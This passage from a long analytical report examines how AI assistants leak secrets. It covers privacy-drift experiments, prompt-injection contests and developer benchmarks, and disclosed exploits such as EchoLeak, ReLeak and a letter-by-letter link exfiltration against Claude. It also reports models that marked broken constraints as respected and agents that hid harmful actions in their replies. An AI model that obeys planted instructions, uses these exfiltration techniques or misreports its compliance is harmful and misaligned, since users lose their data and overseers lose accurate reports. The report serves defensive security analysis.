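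Refusals leak more information in long conversations because the other party can compare many of them. For example, a bidder can suggest one price after another and see where the assistant turns evasive. To prevent this, the assistant would have to decline in the same words across a range of topics, including harmless ones, which would make it much less pleasant to deal with.

### Secrets that outlast the topic

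Suppose the bakery's owner tells the assistant her private phone number, then discusses the lease and the ovens for a while. The number is still in the context, so the model can still use it. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested whether a change of topic makes a model less likely to repeat such information.

In each of the test's 1,000 conversations, the user mentions one invented item in the opening turn: a phone number, an email address, a credit card number or a US Social Security number. Up to six turns on other subjects follow before a request for the item. The request has three versions, run separately: a plain question, a question with a reason attached, and an urgent demand. A conversation counts as leaking if any of the three gets the model to reveal the item. DeepSeek-R1 leaked in 38.7% of conversations, GPT-OSS-120B in 47.7% and Qwen3-VL-235B in 54.6%. The rates for a single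 request were lower, between 22.0% and 40.6%. Urgency reduced leaking in one model and slightly increased it in another.

The kind of information mattered far more than the wording. The table gives the share of requests that obtained the item.

| Item | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | 0.14% | 1.11% | 5.97% |
| Credit card number | 0.00% | 0.39% | 4.01% |
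| Email address | 78.24% | 57.11% | 81.13% |
| Phone number | 70.89% | 46.13% | 57.24% |

The overall percentages are therefore averages of two very different behaviours, and a test with more card numbers and fewer email addresses would have produced a much lower overall percentage. The bank experiment showed the same pattern. Maldonado Romero suspects that the models react to the format of a number and lack a general concept of confidential information.

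Leakage dipped after about three of the six turns and then rose again. Maldonado Romero proposes a "privacy half-life", the shortest gap after which leakage stays at or below a tenth of its starting rate, and no model reached it. This is unsurprising because the conversations were short. Even those with six turns in between averaged 568 words, about a page of text, and a current model can easily find a phone number on a page. The experiment shows that changing the subject does not hide a secret in a conversation this short, but it did not test conversations of a hundred pages.

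It is unclear whether any of this is a leak. In these conversations, a user gives the assistant a phone number and a later user message asks for it back, with no sign that a different person has taken over. Under contextual integrity, it is hard to name a norm that this breaks, because the information returns to the person it concerns, who supplied it a few minutes earlier. Someone who asks an assistant to fill in a form expects it to remember the number. One could even argue that the models were overcautious with Social Security numbers and wrong to refuse.

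Maldonado Romero answers that the next request may not come from the same person. Several people may share a session, or a document may contain a planted instruction to reveal the number. These are real risks. If the owner uses the assistant on a tablet at the counter and a bidder picks it up, the assistant may well tell him what she typed. But the experiment does not include that situation in a form the model could recognise. To measure leaks, it would need pairs of conversations that end with the same request, once from the original user and once from someone who is visibly a different person. A good model would answer the original user and refuse the other person, as in the password test by Sam and colleagues. Without such pairs, 54.6% measures how available the information is, which is only one factor in the chance of a leak.

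### Memory and summaries

Starting a new session empties the context, but many assistants keep notes about a user and load them into later sessions. The owner's price could then be in the context of a conversation about flour deliveries. Maldonado Romero tested only single sessions, so the figures above do not cover leaks from saved notes.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), researchers told eight commercial models to protect a secret number while answering harmless, unrelated prompts, then tried to work out the number from the answers alone. They found that a secret in the context can subtly influence what a model writes about other things, and that the strength of this influence varies between models. They used what they learned to strengthen attacks on stored user memories, and recovered complete Social Security numbers from an agent built like a commercial product.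 For the bakery, this means that notes about the price are a risk even in sessions where nobody brings up the sale, so it is safest if the software does not load them.

Stored notes can carry planted instructions too, although DeepSeek Chat ignored those in Wang's experiment.

When a conversation grows too long, the software around many agents replaces the older part with a summary written by a model. The system prompt normally survives because the software adds it afresh each time, but a rule given elsewhere may not. For example, the owner might write in her tenth message that bidders must not hear about her illness, and the summary might mention the illness but omit the instruction. That is worse than losing the whole message, because the assistant would still have the fact but not the instruction to withhold it. In Gamage's experiment, the eight rules arrived in a document at turn 2, which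 is the sort of text that a summary would compress.

The experiments by Gamage, Maldonado Romero, Kruthof, and Dongre and colleagues don't show how often summaries lose rules, because they all left the full conversation in place. Kruthof's results suggest that checking whether a summary contains every rule would not be enough, because models that could recite a constraint word for word still broke it. An operator can avoid much of the problem by putting standing rules in the system prompt instead of the conversation, and by leaving the most sensitive facts out of both.

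### Repeating the rules

Gamage recommends repeating a fading rule before the safe turn depth, which means at least every ten turns for Mistral and every seven for Qwen, and writes that this restores compliance. But none of the three sets of trials included a repeated rule. Ten turns also seems much too long an interval. Mistral was given the rules at turn 2 and followed the one on bullet points only 73% of the time at turn 5. Even if each repetition fully restored compliance, it would be no higher than 73% three turns later.

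Dongre and colleagues tested reminders by restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 to the models that played customers. Average divergence from GPT-4.1 fell by 6% to 12%, and scores from a model that judged how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. In some cases drift resumed after the reminder. On the rewriting task, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version, which contradicts the paper's description of a consistent fall. Reminders apparently help a little on average, but the effects are small enough that chance could reverse them.

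Kruthof paused some of the pressed conversations after turns 2 and 4 to have the model review the brief. The table shows how often the final proposal stretched or broke a constraint the model could restate.

| Model | Pressure only | Pressure with two reviews of the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 55.4% | 36.0% |
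| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 25.0% |

Qwen clearly improved, and so did Sonnet, whose rate fell from 100% to 55% in the few dozen runs where the output length limit did not cut off the final answer. A stricter judge scored Sonnet, so its row is not comparable with the others. The remaining three models barely changed. This makes sense if they had never lost track of the brief but gave more weight to the latest request, because a reminder would then add nothing new.

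Repeating a rule takes little effort, so an operator may as well do it, preferably just before the model replies to an outsider. But operators shouldn't rely on repetition without testing it on the particular model.

### Shorter sessions

Gamage also suggests ending the session, or clearing the context, before a critical rule becomes unreliable, which for Mistral would be at about 15,000 tokens. Shorter sessions should reduce any risk that grows with accumulated text. They also limit the total risk from a small, constant chance of a leak in each reply. If that chance is 1%, the total risk is just under 10% over ten replies and 45% over sixty. However, six sessions of ten replies carry the same total risk as one session of sixty, unless the bidder gives up.

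A turn limit does little against steering, since most of the change in Kruthof's runs with Flash-Lite came at the second turn. A limit also does not remove the secret price if the software loads it into every new session.

It may be better to end a session whenever the other party changes. If the assistant starts with an empty context for each bidder and loads only what that bidder may know, it has no earlier statements from the owner or other bidders to repeat. This would solve the problem of the shared tablet, which reminders can't solve because the model can't tell who is holding it. However, bidders would have to repeat themselves, and the assistant could no longer compare two offers in the same session.

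### Reviewing the whole conversation

Some leaks are visible only when several messages are read together. An assistant might mention in one reply that the owner won't sell for less than last year's turnover, then give the turnover twenty messages later to answer a question about taxes. Together the replies reveal the owner's minimum price, but a reviewer who checks one message at a time would pass both because each looks harmless.

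The reviewer should not be the model that wrote the replies. Kruthof asked the models to include a checklist of constraints with their final proposals. A separate judge considered 229 of the listed constraints stretched or broken, but the models had marked 223 of these as respected and flagged none. A model that breaks a rule evidently also fails to notice this when checking its own text, so a self-check adds almost nothing.

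Using a separate model to check for violations works somewhat better, but still not well. Kruthof had GPT-5.4-mini name the violated constraints after each turn. This cut the rate for Gemini Flash-Lite by 26 points and made no detectable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama or Qwen, although the samples were small. On 486 constraints that both human raters and the judging model checked, the raters marked 27 as violated and the model marked none.

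A reviewer who reads the conversation afterwards can still tell the owner that the price has leaked, but to prevent the leak, a reviewer must read each draft together with everything already sent. That reviewer also has to know the secret and read the bidder's messages, which exposes it to the same persuasion as the assistant. A control in ordinary code does not depend on the context at all. To catch the two remarks about turnover, however, the code would need labels on both the turnover figure and the price, and somebody would have to realise beforehand that the two figures are related.

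## Competitions and developers' tests of current models

Researchers who test a model usually write the attacks themselves or have a program write them, so the results depend on what a few people or one program can come up with. A competition invites hundreds of strangers to attack the model, usually for prize money. They start from different ideas, watch how the model responds and abandon what fails. It hardly matters if most of them are unskilled, because the defence has failed if even one contestant gets the secret.

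### Two early contests

In 2024, SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, held a contest on protecting this kind of secret. Each defending team had to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 from revealing a short random string in its system prompt. The team wrote instructions for the model and could add filters that checked its output. Other teams then chatted with the defended models and tried to extract the string. They held more than 137,000 chats and broke every defence at least once, though this doesn't show how often each defence would fail. The models are long obsolete, but the set-up is close to the bakery's, since a bidder can also talk to the assistant for as long as he likes.

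LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft and several academic partners opened at the end of 2024, tested indirect injection. Participants could not talk to the target, an email assistant, so they sent mail to its simulated user and tried to make the assistant send an email. To succeed, a participant's mail had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past any detector, and make the assistant call its email tool with the right recipient and text. The 839 participants submitted about 208,000 different attacks. The assistant's email only had to contain a prescribed confirmation, so a successful attack opened a leak channel but did not have to send anything from the mailbox through it.

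### The Gray Swan competition

The security firm Gray Swan ran a three-week contest on newer models, with $40,000 in prizes, in cooperation with several AI developers and with government institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%.

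A participant saw the transcript of an agent at work, with a gap in text that an outsider could have written, such as the body of an email or a comment in a program. The participant filled the gap, and the model continued from there for one turn, in which it could use several tools. In one scenario, the user wanted to know about urgent emails, and the participant had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

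In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Code checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer, and a model's developer mattered more than its general ability. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not choose an easy target by reputation.

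These rates probably overstate what a stranger could do to a real assistant. Participants read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a bidder sees neither the owner's request nor the assistant's tools. Gray Swan also switched off the reasoning that most of the models can do before they answer. Dziemian and colleagues tested only one model, Kimi K2, both ways, and ready-made attacks on it succeeded 35% of the time without reasoning and 30% with it.

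However, the concealment check makes the rates too low for leaks. A bidder who has the price no longer needs to hide the attack from the owner, but an attack that obtained the price would have counted as a failure if the final reply contained a clue to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply concealed the action in about half of those. Opus 4.5's replies concealed just under a quarter of its harmful actions, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its official rate.

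Leaks were only part of the contest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scenarios in Gray Swan's arena cover data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.) Dziemian and colleagues mostly discuss examples of sabotage in detail, such as a missed deadline or a backdoor in a program. Their main results give rates by model and by type of agent, so the percentages measure harmful actions in general, not leaks specifically. Attacks succeeded most often, in 4.82% of attempts, against agents that call tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, which are the closest to the bakery assistant. The rate was 3.13% for agents that operate a screen and mouse and 2.51% for coding agents.

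Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks from the contest on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical texts, which presented the exchange as a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. It came from a single participant, as did three of the four other families that worked widely. This is the clearest advantage of testing with a large crowd, because a small team would probably not have included that person.

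### What repeated attempts add

Participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the published rates, although only one attempt in 200 succeeded. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. The number of scenarios beaten matters more to an owner with one secret than the success rate per attempt, because a single success reveals the secret.

For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is, as before,

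1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. Attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

| Attempts | Prediction if attempts are independent | Prediction if 37% of scenarios are unbreakable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
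| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63% |

After a hundred attempts, the attackers had still failed against more than a third of their targets. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have succeeded against each target. The attempts were therefore not independent, and one that follows fifty failures is less likely to succeed than the first was.

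The third column shows one way this can happen. It assumes that no attack works in 37% of scenarios and that every attempt in the other 63% has the same chance of success. That chance must be 4.7% ÷ 0.63, or about 7.5%, to produce the measured average. After ten attempts, attackers would have succeeded in 54% of the breakable scenarios, or 34% of all scenarios, which is very close to the measured 33.6%. The 37% comes from the last measured figure, so only the middle row tests this explanation. The curve would also flatten if attempts resembled one another, and a thousand attempts might break some of the scenarios counted as unbreakable.

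This is less reassuring for an individual user than for users on average, because someone like the bakery's owner does not know whether her assistant is one of the breakable cases. If it is, a bidder with this model and these attacks would have a better than even chance of succeeding within nine attempts.

The reported attack success rates against Opus 4.5 are 0.5%, 4.7%, 33.6%, 35% and 63%. All are correct, but they come from tests that differ in the attacks used, the number of attempts and whether concealment was required. Comparing the 0.5% with another model's 33.6% would therefore not show which model is more resistant to attack.

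### The newest models

The models in the contest date from 2025, and developers have since reported much lower rates. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark of planted instructions, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came next, with 2.6% and 2.8%. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that a Fable and a Mythos of the same generation are one underlying model with different safeguards. The 0.2-point gap between them therefore comes from chance or from the safeguards, and a ranking based on a few tenths of a point means little.

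Anthropic also tested Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios and recorded no successful attack. That result depended on Auto Mode, which scans incoming data for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% of the time against the smaller Sonnet 5. The zero was therefore measured on a product with three layers of protection, and a company that builds its own assistant on Opus 5 should expect a rate closer to 3.7%. Even for the full product, zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with up to about 2.3% of such scenarios being breakable, assuming the 129 are a fair sample.

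A model can improve in one setting and get worse in another. In June 2026, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that the same card, despite its reassuring headline, also records weaker protection against prompt injection, and finds comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Both accounts can be accurate, but a reader of the summary would learn only of the improvement. By September, Anthropic was describing Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external benchmark.

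OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack other models. In these tests, planted instructions succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The rate for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was 0.21%. When the attacker talked to the model directly, the rate was about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.01% for Astra.

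A buyer needs to check which GPT-6 model these figures describe. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resists 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If OpenAI used the same indirect test for both models, planted instructions succeed nearly fourteen times as often on GPT-6 Sol as on Astra.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training. For its jailbreak tests, it kept some attackers out of training to see whether the resistance would carry over to them, but it doesn't say it did this for the injection tests. The 0.21% may therefore partly reflect Astra's training against GPT-Red in particular. Astra was less resistant to Gray Swan's attacks. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the rate on Gray Swan's benchmark was 8.5%.

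The corresponding figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 27.0%, more than three times Astra's. OpenAI says it tested Astra with safeguards enabled but does not say whether GPT-5.6 Sol had them enabled too, so some of the improvement may come from the safeguards rather than the model.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% may not be comparable, although both come from Gray Swan tests that allow 15 attempts. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two contests in 2026, and it is not clear that Anthropic used the same attacks or comparable safeguards. A fair comparison needs one tester who treats all the models alike, as the security firm PromptArmor does in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Every model had the same number of attempts and the same medium reasoning effort.

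| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

Here Astra did slightly better than Opus 5, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, did no better than Opus 5. Fable's figure probably applies to Mythos 5.2 as well, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the extra safeguards on Fable as protection against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, not against injection. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 is too large to be explained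 by sampling error. According to the software vendor Future AGI, Google has also reported progress on Gray Swan's benchmark, at least for Gemini 4 Argon.

PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it gains from high rates, while the developers gain from low ones. Its attacks are variations on ones its own researchers discovered, so a model that resists those particular methods will score well. Data theft is again only one of several goals, along with ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. Still, the two benchmarks come from different firms and both show a drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, from 27.0% to 8.5% on one and from 33.3% to 7.6% on the other, which is good evidence of a real improvement.

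### Whether injection is nearly solved

The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents. There is a serious case for this, since no planted instruction got through the complete product in 129 scenarios, and the best models now resist most attacks by firms that specialise in breaking them. The attack success rates from 2024 are no longer typical of language models.

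However, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that no model is completely immune, even after training against attacks, and that it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. OpenAI said in December 2025, before these results, that the problem may never go away. The results do not refute this or address the argument that a model cannot recognise a false claim when it has no evidence against it.

The recent rates also somewhat overstate how well new models resist attacks. Developers measure these rates mostly with attacks that worked on older models, and Gray Swan gives each partner company the attacks on its own models so that the company can improve them. Most attacks in the collection that Dziemian and colleagues assembled came from contests against weaker models, and such attacks rarely work on stronger ones. Opus 4.5 resisted 97.5% of that collection, but participants who attacked it directly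 beat it in more than a third of scenarios. A new contest against Opus 5 or Gemini 4 Carbon would be a much better test than another run of the old attacks.

Both views can be right, depending on how many attacks an operator expects. At a success rate of 0.21%, a firm that gets ten hostile mails a year can expect one success in about 48 years, while a mail provider whose assistants read 10,000 hostile mails a day can expect 21 successes every day. These averages hold even if the attempts are not independent. Injection is close enough to solved for the small firm, provided its attackers are no better than GPT-Red. It is not solved for the mail provider, and an attacker who finds one attack that works can send it to every customer at once.

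Both calculations also assume that the model is the only weak point, but researchers have found serious flaws in the software of these developers' products.

### Leaks, framing and long conversations

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a more direct test of whether an agent leaks secrets than tests of whether it deletes a file or approves a payment. A program writes a malicious email, observes the agent's response and keeps refining the email to make the attack as strong as Google can. The email then has to work on many conversations that the attacker has not seen, and it succeeds only if it extracts sensitive information from them. This is harder for the attacker than Gray Swan's contest, in which participants could read the conversation, and it matches the position of a bidder who does not know the price.

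OpenAI measured another kind of leak by giving its models office tasks in mail, messaging and sales programs. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and files that were easy to confuse, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The policy is on by default for users.

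| Model | Data leaked, no policy | Data leaked, with policy | Unauthorised messages, no policy | Unauthorised messages, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15.4% | 8.5% | 15.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6% | 4.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.1% | 8.8% | 12.9% | 8.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy cut the older models' leaks by roughly 40% to 50% but did not reduce Astra's, possibly because a model asks for confirmation only when it notices that an action is sensitive. Astra may already avoid the leaks it recognises. The remaining leaks would then come from actions it mistakes for ordinary work, and an instruction to ask first would not prevent them. OpenAI designed the tasks to cause mistakes, so 4.5% is not the rate in everyday use, and it is not comparable with the 0.21% for planted instructions. Still, it suggests that the bakery's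 owner should worry at least as much about a plausible misunderstanding as about a planted instruction.

That table is also the closest these developers' tests come to testing framing. Gray Swan's scenarios partly resemble framing, because the harmful action is always similar to the agent's current task. But Dziemian and colleagues did not vary the degree of similarity, so their results can't show how much a closer match would help an attacker. The three tactics with the highest success rates in their analysis imitate the model's own reasoning, tell it to stop thinking critically, or promise rewards and threaten punishment. These are attempts to gain authority over the model, not to make a leak look proper. In one OpenAI test, a message board contained instructions for agents to disclose private information and commit other improper acts. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time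 and Astra never did, but open invitations to misconduct are easier to distrust than something that looks legitimate, such as an accountant's letter.

These tests almost entirely omit context drift. In the Gray Swan contest, the model received a finished transcript and acted for a single turn, so participants could not build up trust or adapt to its replies within a conversation. OpenAI lets automated attackers adapt over many turns and counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt in the attacker's budget, but these attackers attempt jailbreaks and do not try to extract a secret from the context. Among these tests, only the 2024 SaTML contest let people talk at length to a model that had been given a secret to protect, and its results apply to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

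## Leaks shown or observed in deployed products

Competitions and developers' tests use invented data and simulated mailboxes. Security researchers test whether a deployed product would leak a customer's files by attacking the product itself, normally from accounts they control. When an attack works, they report it to the vendor and then publish it, usually after the vendor has fixed the flaw. Such a disclosure proves that the product could leak data, but not that any customer's data was leaked.

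News reports often blur the difference between attacks that researchers demonstrate and attacks on real customers. On 5 December 2026, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) announced a "new ReLeak campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". ReLeak is a set of attacks that researchers at the security firm Cato Networks built to test Microsoft's office assistant. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft had already fixed the flaws and that the researchers knew of no cases where the attacks were used against real customers.

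### EchoLeak

The best documented disclosure also concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could extract a company's data from it by sending one email, a flaw they called EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the attack worked.

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the employee's mailbox, stored files and Teams chats, along with the company's internal websites, and puts whatever looks relevant into the context. Outsiders can't talk to Copilot, but they can email the employee, so a stranger's text could end up in the context beside confidential files. Researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to click on anything.

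The email still had to turn up in a search. Ravia's team made it long and covered many office topics in it so that many different questions would retrieve it. It then had to get past four safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Detect planted instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links from Copilot's answers | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
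| List of approved image sources | Stop the browser from contacting unknown servers | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch outside addresses on request |
| Source references | Show the employee which documents an answer used | The email told its reader not to refer to it |

Copilot followed the email's instructions and wrote private information into the address of an image. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that information to the attacker. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen only something like a broken image.

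Anything in the context at that moment could leak, including the earlier conversation, so the damage depended on what the employee had asked. A question about a merger, for example, would bring the merger files into the context. The attacker did not need to know what the files contained, because the model picked out the sensitive part.

Two of the four failures were ordinary programming mistakes of a kind web developers have been fixing for decades. The classifier's failure is harder to fix. Ravia points out that the email's instructions could easily pass for instructions to its recipient, which makes detecting them inherently difficult, "though not completely unattainable". Chang and colleagues describe the same difficulty. Ravia proposes checking what data the text directs the model to. An email from outside the company should not be able to direct the model to the company's internal data,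 however polite or plausible its wording.

Microsoft began repairs in the spring, completed them on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install, and Ravia knows of no setting that would have protected them before the repair. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming mail, and that Microsoft reportedly gave customers options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in certain situations. Those options remove untrusted content, one of the three elements in Willison's rule, but without outside mail Copilot can't summarise a customer's complaint.

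Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind because it worked on a real product, though it had no known victims. They report that researchers found the flaw privately and Microsoft fixed it before anyone published. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, found in February 2024, in which an email caused Copilot to fetch information from the inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they say such attacks had seemed largely theoretical before EchoLeak. The earlier attack required a click, and EchoLeak removed that requirement.

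Official severity scores don't settle how serious EchoLeak was either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The scores are based on how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow, and they don't include an estimate of how many attackers have tried.

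### New flaws in the repaired product

In June 2026, a year after the advisory, researchers at the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. This time the employee had to click on a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters against suspicious links were unlikely to stop it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). An attacker could have obtained emails and meeting details. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) adds one-time login codes to the list. Microsoft marked the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5, while the National Vulnerability Database again gave 7.5. Microsoft had scored EchoLeak higher than the database did, so a ranking of flaws by score depends on whose scores one uses.

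*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) followed on 3 December 2026 with three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They came from the team that had found EchoLeak and had since moved to Cato Networks. Each attack began with an email that the employee did not need to open. The data left through the address of an image in one attack, through a link to a saved file in another, and through program code that Copilot ran in the third. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Microsoft's documentation wrongly described the environment for running that code as closed to outside traffic. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

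*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. The disclosures support a narrower claim. Microsoft's 2025 fix evidently did not stop strangers' emails from steering Copilot, and people who looked for other ways to get data out found three. But nobody has published how many attempts the team needed in 2025 or in 2026. If finding a working attack took a week the first time and six months the second, the product would have become much safer, but the two disclosures would still look much alike.

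ReLeak shows that a leading vendor's assistant could still leak information through an unread email in the autumn of 2026, when the best models were resisting well over 90% of attacks in tests. EchoLeak therefore can't be dismissed just because its Copilot ran on GPT-4, which is long out of date.

### Four other disclosures from the summer of 2026

Researchers disclosed leaks in four more assistants in July and August 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* covers Rovo, an agent that works across Atlassian's office programs, including Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for shared documents. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports an attack on Grok by Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) covers the consumer version of Copilot. Willison describes how Ayush Paul obtained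 personal details from Claude.

| Assistant | What it could read | Where outside text came in | How the data left | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovo | Jira tasks, Confluence documents, data from connected services | A file the user uploaded | A request to an outside web address | Thanked PromptArmor in May; no repair by publication in August |
| Grok | The user's chats and other personal information | A web page the user asked it to summarise | A request to an outside web address | Told in June; still leaking in August |
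| Copilot Personal | Connected mail, files and calendars, past chats, stored memory | A link the user clicked on | A request to an outside web address | Told in December 2025; repaired on 18 August 2026 |
| Claude | Notes it had kept from earlier chats | A web page | The choice of which links to open | Repaired by mid-July 2026 |

The Rovo and Grok flaws were both open when the reports appeared, though they may have been fixed since. PromptArmor published its report after more than two months, during which Atlassian assigned a case number and then stopped replying. Publishing an unfixed flaw warns users but also informs attackers. For customers, PromptArmor's most useful finding is that the attack worked even in organisations that had turned off web search for Rovo. An administrator would reasonably assume that this setting stopped Rovo from contacting outside websites. Anyone who relies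 on such a setting should test it with a canary secret, because the software may still be able to do things the label suggests are turned off.

In Grok's case, the planted instructions were disguised. The scanner checking the model's input didn't flag them because it examined the text only as written, but the model was capable enough to recover their meaning. A scanner simpler than the model it protects will always miss some texts that the model can understand.

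In the Copilot Personal case, the link opened Copilot with the attacker's request already filled in and submitted it without waiting for the user. The model therefore received the request as if the user had typed it. Even a model that perfectly followed the order of authority, with users above web pages and documents, would have obeyed. The software had attributed the attacker's text to the user, and only a change to the software could correct that.

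Press reports misidentified this product too. SC Media reported that the flaw was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. The United Nations University says it affected only Copilot Personal, which agrees with Varonis. The mistake matters to a company deciding whether its files were at risk, although SearchLeak had exposed the company version to a similar attack two months earlier.

Varonis also showed that a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's stored memory when the user asked for a summary. The instructions then applied in every later conversation, even after a password change, until somebody deleted them by hand.

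### A leak through the choice of links

The attack on Claude got around a rule that Anthropic had designed to prevent leaks through web addresses. Claude could not open addresses it had composed itself, only those that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ordinary code enforced the rule, so planted instructions to the model could not override it.

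Paul's page gave Claude a link for each letter of the alphabet and presented the links as part of a login procedure for AI assistants. Every link was on a page Claude had already opened, so the rule allowed all of them. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one at a time, and the server recorded the order. Each request revealed only one letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so a ten-letter name takes ten requests.

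Kim and colleagues had listed the order of tool calls as a possible channel, and here a closely related signal leaked real words from a commercial product. The leaked details were also the kind that models protected least in the bank experiment, so Paul's attack might have worked less well if the page had included a request for a card number.

Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting Claude open links it finds on pages it has fetched. This makes the tool less useful for research, where people often follow links from page to page. Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying its own staff had already found the problem. If so, the company knew for some time that the product in use had a working leak, as vendors do during almost every repair.

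### When a vendor calls it a flaw

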